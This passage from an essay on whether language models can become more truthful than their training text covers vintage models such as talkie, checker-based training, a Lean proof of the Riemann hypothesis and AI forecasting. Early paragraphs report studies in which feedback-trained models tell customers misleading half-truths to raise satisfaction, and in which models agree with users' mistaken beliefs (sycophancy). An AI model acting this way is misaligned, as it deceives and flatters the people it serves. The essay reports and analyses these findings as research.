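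The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. The training rewarded customer satisfaction measured before customers could discover the truth, and the main test used the same kind of shop. Misleading half-truths became 58 percentage points more common in that test, but only about 8 points more common on a broader set of advice scenarios and about 4 on political questions. The fine-tuned models also had only seven or eight billion parameters. Human feedback can therefore make a model much less truthful, but these figures are not an estimate of its effect on commercial models.

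Agreeing with users to please them is called sycophancy. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one, and that models trained to predict people's preferences did too. In the test of psychology myths described earlier, models generally accepted more myths from users who claimed to believe them. The test didn't include the same models before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether human feedback was responsible. A model might also agree with users because it continues conversations as people on the web do. Training on example answers can do harm too, since it caused most of the fall in TruthfulQA scores described earlier.

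Some of the effect may be easy to reverse without more training. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as losing a pay rise by admitting that a colleague had done the work. The models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to choose at once, and more often when they reasoned first. Rewording the dilemma also reversed deceptive choices much more often than honest ones. But Liang and colleagues found that reasoning first made half-truths 11.5 points more common in GPT-4o-mini. Both results can be right, because recommending honesty to someone else is a different task from giving a customer accurate information.

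### Experiments that can separate the explanations

The simplest way to check what fine-tuning changed is to make the model answer every question, before and after. If it gets the same number right, fine-tuning has changed only which questions it answers when it is free to decline.

If the fine-tuned model gets more questions right, researchers can look for the new right answers among many samples from the original model. If an answer was already fairly common there, fine-tuning only had to make it more likely. A single appearance among hundreds of samples is weak evidence of this, because guessing could produce it. A model that picked birthdays at random would hit the right date at least once in 256 attempts about half the time, so the answer should appear more often than guessing would produce.

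Invented facts give a cleaner test of whether fine-tuning adds knowledge, because the original model can't have learned them from its corpus. If training on them improves answers about those facts alone, the model has learned new information. Experiments with implanted false facts have shown that fine-tuning can add claims, so there is no reason to think that it can't add true ones. Improvement on unrelated questions suggests instead that the model has become better at choosing among answers it could already give, as when fine-tuning on a few true answers made a model more truthful about other subjects.

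None of these checks shows whether the model chooses by truth or by popular belief. Researchers could test this by adapting the experiment proposed earlier for probes. They would fine-tune a pretrained model only on uncontroversial facts, then ask it questions that most texts in its corpus get wrong. If it switched from the common answer to the true one, fine-tuning would have made it more truthful than most of its corpus without supplying the answers. If it repeated the myths more confidently, fine-tuning would only have taught it to give the accepted answer.

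## Can a model reach truths that its corpus does not state?

A model can reach truths that its corpus does not state by inferring them from its texts or by getting new information from a checker, an experiment or later events. In the lighthouse example, a reader could work out the year from a memoir and an insurance register, although neither gave it. If the register were wrong too, more reading would not help, but someone could still visit the tower and look for a date on the foundation stone.

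### Weighing evidence or repeating an answer

In 2024 Owain Evans, who co-created TruthfulQA, asked whether a model that gives a true answer has weighed the evidence or is only repeating the texts it favours. He thought this depended mostly on whether the model reasons in writing before it answers. A model that immediately answers that Fermat's Last Theorem is true does so because reliable texts say it is, and has almost certainly not gone through the proof.

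Evans compares such quick answers to a vote among stored passages. A passage counts for more if it is relevant to the question and resembles the sources that fine-tuning rewarded. The vote fails when nearly all the writers are wrong. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning is more likely to determine the answer, though it doesn't always.

One reply is that people also rely on authority, since few who accept Fermat's theorem have read the proof. That is fair, but models that follow authorities will also share their errors. A better reply, which Evans accepts, is that models correctly answer sums that appear in no text, which a vote among texts cannot explain. So models do some reasoning before they write anything. This reasoning may be limited, since in the experiment on skill generalisation, a model was far better at combining two facts when it could write down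 the intermediate step.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests how much a model relies on recognising a case. The researchers gave an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters pairs of rival explanations and asked it which one was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's relativity was of Lorentz's aether theory. Some descriptions used the real names, and others replaced every name and symbol.

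| Episode | Real names | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics on how well each explanation fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two constructed episodes | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model still did well on relativity when the names were disguised, because 1/√(1 − v²) is easy to recognise whatever the symbols are called. Without that episode, accuracy falls from 83% with real names to 35% with disguised ones, where guessing would score 50%. This suggests that the model mostly remembered which explanation was which. But its accuracy also fell on the two constructed episodes, which it presumably could not have remembered from history books, so meaningful names may help a model to reason as well as to recall. The experiment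 is small, with 12 attempts per episode in each condition.

Some critics doubt that language models ever use evidence properly. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes videos in which chatbots correctly identified a pen's colour and brand but didn't update their predictions when they saw new evidence. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that developers could train a chatbot to solve this problem without fixing the underlying weakness. The videos show that chatbots can ignore evidence, but a few failures can't show that they always do.

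### Models that have read only old text

A cleaner test would be to ask a model for something that people discovered only after its texts were written. Telling a current model to forget recent decades does not work well. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), later knowledge still affects its answers, especially when that knowledge relates only indirectly to the question. Researchers have therefore trained "vintage" models from scratch on old text, as Evans proposed in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. Old texts also share the scientific errors of their time, so voting cannot remove those errors.

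Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a vintage model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same design and amount of computation. talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

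Poor transcription may explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on machine transcriptions of old books learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

Levine and colleagues also tested the models on Python, a programming language that appeared about 60 years after talkie's texts end. They put a few example programs in the prompt and asked for new ones. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though their results improved slowly with size. Their correct answers were all simple one-line programs or small changes to an example. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

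Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was right. A program that the model writes only 1% of the time will turn up at least once in 100 attempts with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A lucky edit could therefore pass the test. The share of attempts that made the right change would be better evidence.

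*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. The paper compares it with other vintage models on school science and knowledge of historical events. The table shows science scores before fine-tuning and event scores after it. An answer counts as knowledge of an event if it adds correct information to what the question states, even if it gets the year wrong.

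| Model | Text ends | Easier science | Harder science | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, a modern model | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | not tested | not tested |

Most of the science questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and two of the three vintage models scored close to that on the harder set. Modern wording puts vintage models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the modern Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. Even so, models this weak at school science seem unlikely to make new discoveries.

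### How later knowledge gets in

If a vintage model produced a later discovery, researchers would first have to rule out that its training text described that discovery. Levine and colleagues' own models are contaminated, although they describe vintage models as free of contamination by construction. An earlier 7-billion-parameter talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, even though the researchers had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases.

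Luo and colleagues found out how TypewriterLM had learned about two events after its cutoff, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library records sometimes date a journal by the year it began, so volumes printed decades later passed the date filter. General relativity could get into a corpus with a 1911 cutoff the same way, through later volumes of physics journals.

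The leakage rates in the table can understate how many later events are in a corpus, because a leak is detectable only if the model learned the event. talkie's rate of 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025, but it had learned only 53% of the events before its cutoff. If it learned leaked events equally well, its corpus would contain about 1.7% of the later events. The same calculation gives about 3% for TypewriterLM. The real figures could be higher, since leaked events probably appear in fewer texts, or lower, if some of the answers were lucky guesses.

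Fine-tuning can also bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and one version wrote in the list format of modern web articles. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting TypewriterLM's training answers to words from a historical passage and a short list of function words such as "the". GPT-1900, by contrast, learned from answers that a modern model wrote freely.

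### Do vintage models repeat the errors of their time?

None of these projects reports how often a vintage model accepts the scientific errors of its period. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Scored by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, talkie got 44% of the knowledge and inference questions right, compared with 34% for its modern twin, which has the same design. The difference most likely comes from their training texts. But the right answers come from texts of the period, so a high score shows that a model imitates its period well, and a model could lose points for rejecting an error that people believed at the time.

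A model trained on old texts can also describe things those texts don't mention in terms taken from them. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that generated grammatically perfect text explaining the internet in terms of Qing dynasty manufacturing quotas and Bitcoin in terms of ritual jade. GPT-2 XL, which was trained on web pages, generated false claims just as fluently, so the problem isn't unique to old corpora.

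A direct test would not be hard to build. For their role-play experiments, Sturgeon and colleagues asked for 120 false statements that Charles Darwin would have believed in about 1882, separate from claims that people at the time already knew were false. Researchers could put both sets to a model trained on text up to 1882. A model that followed the majority would accept the first set and reject the second. Historians should check the statements, because the instructions for producing them include phlogiston as an example of a belief from Darwin's time, but chemists had abandoned it by about 1800.

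The most informative questions would be those on which a minority was right. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, citing matching coastlines and fossils on either side of the Atlantic. Most geologists still disagreed in 1930. If talkie answered that the continents move and supported this with evidence from its corpus, it would have gone beyond the most common answer. A rejection would be harder to interpret, because nobody had yet found a convincing mechanism and a careful reader in 1930 might have rejected the idea too.

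### Could a model discover relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a more ambitious test, which is to train a model on everything known by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at this kind of reconstruction. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.29 billion parameters, on text from before 1900.

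An independent discovery by GPT-1900 would be hard to believe, because the pretrained model did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions. If a fine-tuned version wrote something resembling Einstein's ideas, the modern answers used in fine-tuning would be an obvious possible source. A convincing attempt would need a stronger model, fine-tuning without modern text, and a search of the corpus for the supposedly discovered idea. The model would also have to work out consequences of the idea, since a vague sentence about light or gravity could match a later theory by chance.

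Some researchers think the obstacle is deeper. On one view of science, associated with Jürgen Schmidhuber, a discovery is a shorter description of the observations. A model that compresses its data well enough should then be able to find it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) objects that this leaves out discoveries like Max Planck's. Classical physics predicted that a hot object would give off unlimited energy at high frequencies. Planck avoided this by assuming that energy comes in packets of size

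E = hν,

where ν is the frequency and h a constant. Classical theory contained no such possibility, so on this argument neither generalising from the data nor deducing from the theory would have led to it.

The history supports the objection less than it seems to. Planck first found a formula that fitted the measurements, and only then looked for an assumption that would explain it. A system that proposed many formulas and tested them against data might at least find the formula. It is unclear whether it would then adopt such a strange assumption.

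Invented worlds avoid the problem of leaks because no text describes their laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides the task into finding a regularity in raw observations, stating it so that others can apply it, making predictions, and reviewing the theory. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* adds that if AI systems could find simple laws in artificial worlds but made no comparable advance in the real one, the remaining laws of physics might just be too complex or too hard to test.

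### Reward in place of imitation

In his talk on vintage models, Evans suggests that better standards than imitation can come from people who judge a model's answers, from an algorithm that computes whether an answer is right, or from historical data. Of these, the algorithm differs most clearly from imitation.

Instead of minimising the average penalty on the corpus, reinforcement learning with a checker maximises

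E[R(y)], with y drawn from the model,

where R(y) is 1 if the checker accepts the answer y and 0 if it doesn't. How often people have written an answer affects where the model starts but not what earns a reward.

Training with a checker can teach a model to give the right answer even when most of its answers start out wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and the same popular wrong answer 99% of the time. More imitation of the same corpus would leave these figures unchanged, and lowering the temperature would make the right answer rarer. But if each round of training with a checker doubled the odds of the right answer, ten rounds would raise them from 1 to 99 to 1,024 to 99, and the model would be right 91% of the time.

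The model has to produce the right answer at least occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. Long problems are therefore much easier if the checker can test them in parts. If a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right in one attempt out of ten, it would need about 10²⁰ attempts to write the whole proof correctly, but only about 200 attempts at single steps if the checker could test each step before the model moved on.

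A checker is also useful after training. A model can propose an argument, use the checker to find errors and try again, and the people who use the result don't have to trust the model.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The clearest example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein checked and confirmed this proof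 and a later version of 76,000 lines in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, so a model that followed its corpus would have given "probably true" as its answer. But the corpus contained no proof, only failed attempts at one, and a model that imitated those attempts or took a vote among them would have failed too.

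In one sense this is still inference from the texts. The hypothesis follows from axioms found in any library, so a careful reader with unlimited time could have proved it. Lean reliably checked each inference, which a vote among texts can't do, but it added no facts about numbers. The proof therefore meets the highest of the four standards, everything that the corpus implies, on a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for 167 years.

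Claude had human help. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People also had to agree that the statement in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, since a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This is manageable in mathematics because the statement is far shorter than the proof. The achievement also doesn't answer the objection about Planck, because he changed the assumptions.

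### Forecasts that events can score

Forecasting needs information that no corpus can contain, because the events have not happened yet. Once the outcomes are known, developers can train a model on them with the same logarithmic penalty that pretraining applies to text. If 30% of newspaper columns predict a recession in years when the true chance is 10%, a model trained to imitate the columns will settle on 30%, while one trained on the outcomes will settle on 10%, solely because their training data differ.

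*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared AI forecasters with people on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting site Metaculus. A team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was also small in spring 2026, but it was 20 points in spring 2025.

The bots had to answer before the outcomes were known, so they must have inferred something about the future from earlier information. Some of their accuracy may come from averaging, which can cancel out individual errors in a team of ten, but the professionals had the same advantage. The comparison used events to judge the forecasts, but it doesn't show whether the bots had learned from events. Forecasts are also only probabilities, and a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance can be well calibrated without knowing whether it will happen.

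Testing a model's forecasts by waiting for events is slow. Vintage models, which are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, could make it faster. Evans suggests training a model on text up to 2019 and scoring its forecasts for the next five years, including the pandemic. Researchers would have the results immediately, but a single later article that leaked into the training data could reveal an answer.

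talkie has not yet had such a test. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising it found short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. The surprise increased after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* complains that the project claims predictive ability without giving others the evidence to reproduce the experiment. The measurement has another weakness: later events are surprising partly because their descriptions use new names and words. To test forecasting, researchers would have to offer several possible outcomes in similar language and see whether talkie gave the real one a higher probability.

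### Questions that nobody can check so easily

A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on what people believe. Most historical questions, by contrast, can only be checked against surviving documents, which may all repeat the same mistake. A newly discovered letter or a chemical analysis of a document's ink can sometimes settle a question, but a model can't produce that evidence by thinking longer. If the model is trained on historians' ratings of its answers instead, it learns what those historians accept.

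Researchers can test health claims with experiments, but these are slow and noisy. Suppose a habit raises the risk of some disease from 1% to 1.5%. A trial would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and might have to follow them for decades. A model can't run thousands of such trials the way it can test thousands of proofs. Developers can reward a model for agreeing with existing trials, but somebody still has to decide which trials were sound.

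A model may have no verdict to learn from on a contested claim until someone chooses a standard for judging it. Whether a policy is fair is especially hard to settle, because people often disagree about the standard itself. A reward would then teach the model the preferences of whoever designed the reward.

Training on checkable problems might still improve a model's general habits, such as looking for mistakes in its own reasoning, but it is uncertain how far those habits extend to popular myths. In Lu's probe experiments, described earlier, a direction calculated from correct and incorrect maths answers did worse than chance on questions about films. Careful reasoning can also lead to false conclusions if its premises are false, which is why longer reasoning hardly helped the models with implanted false beliefs.
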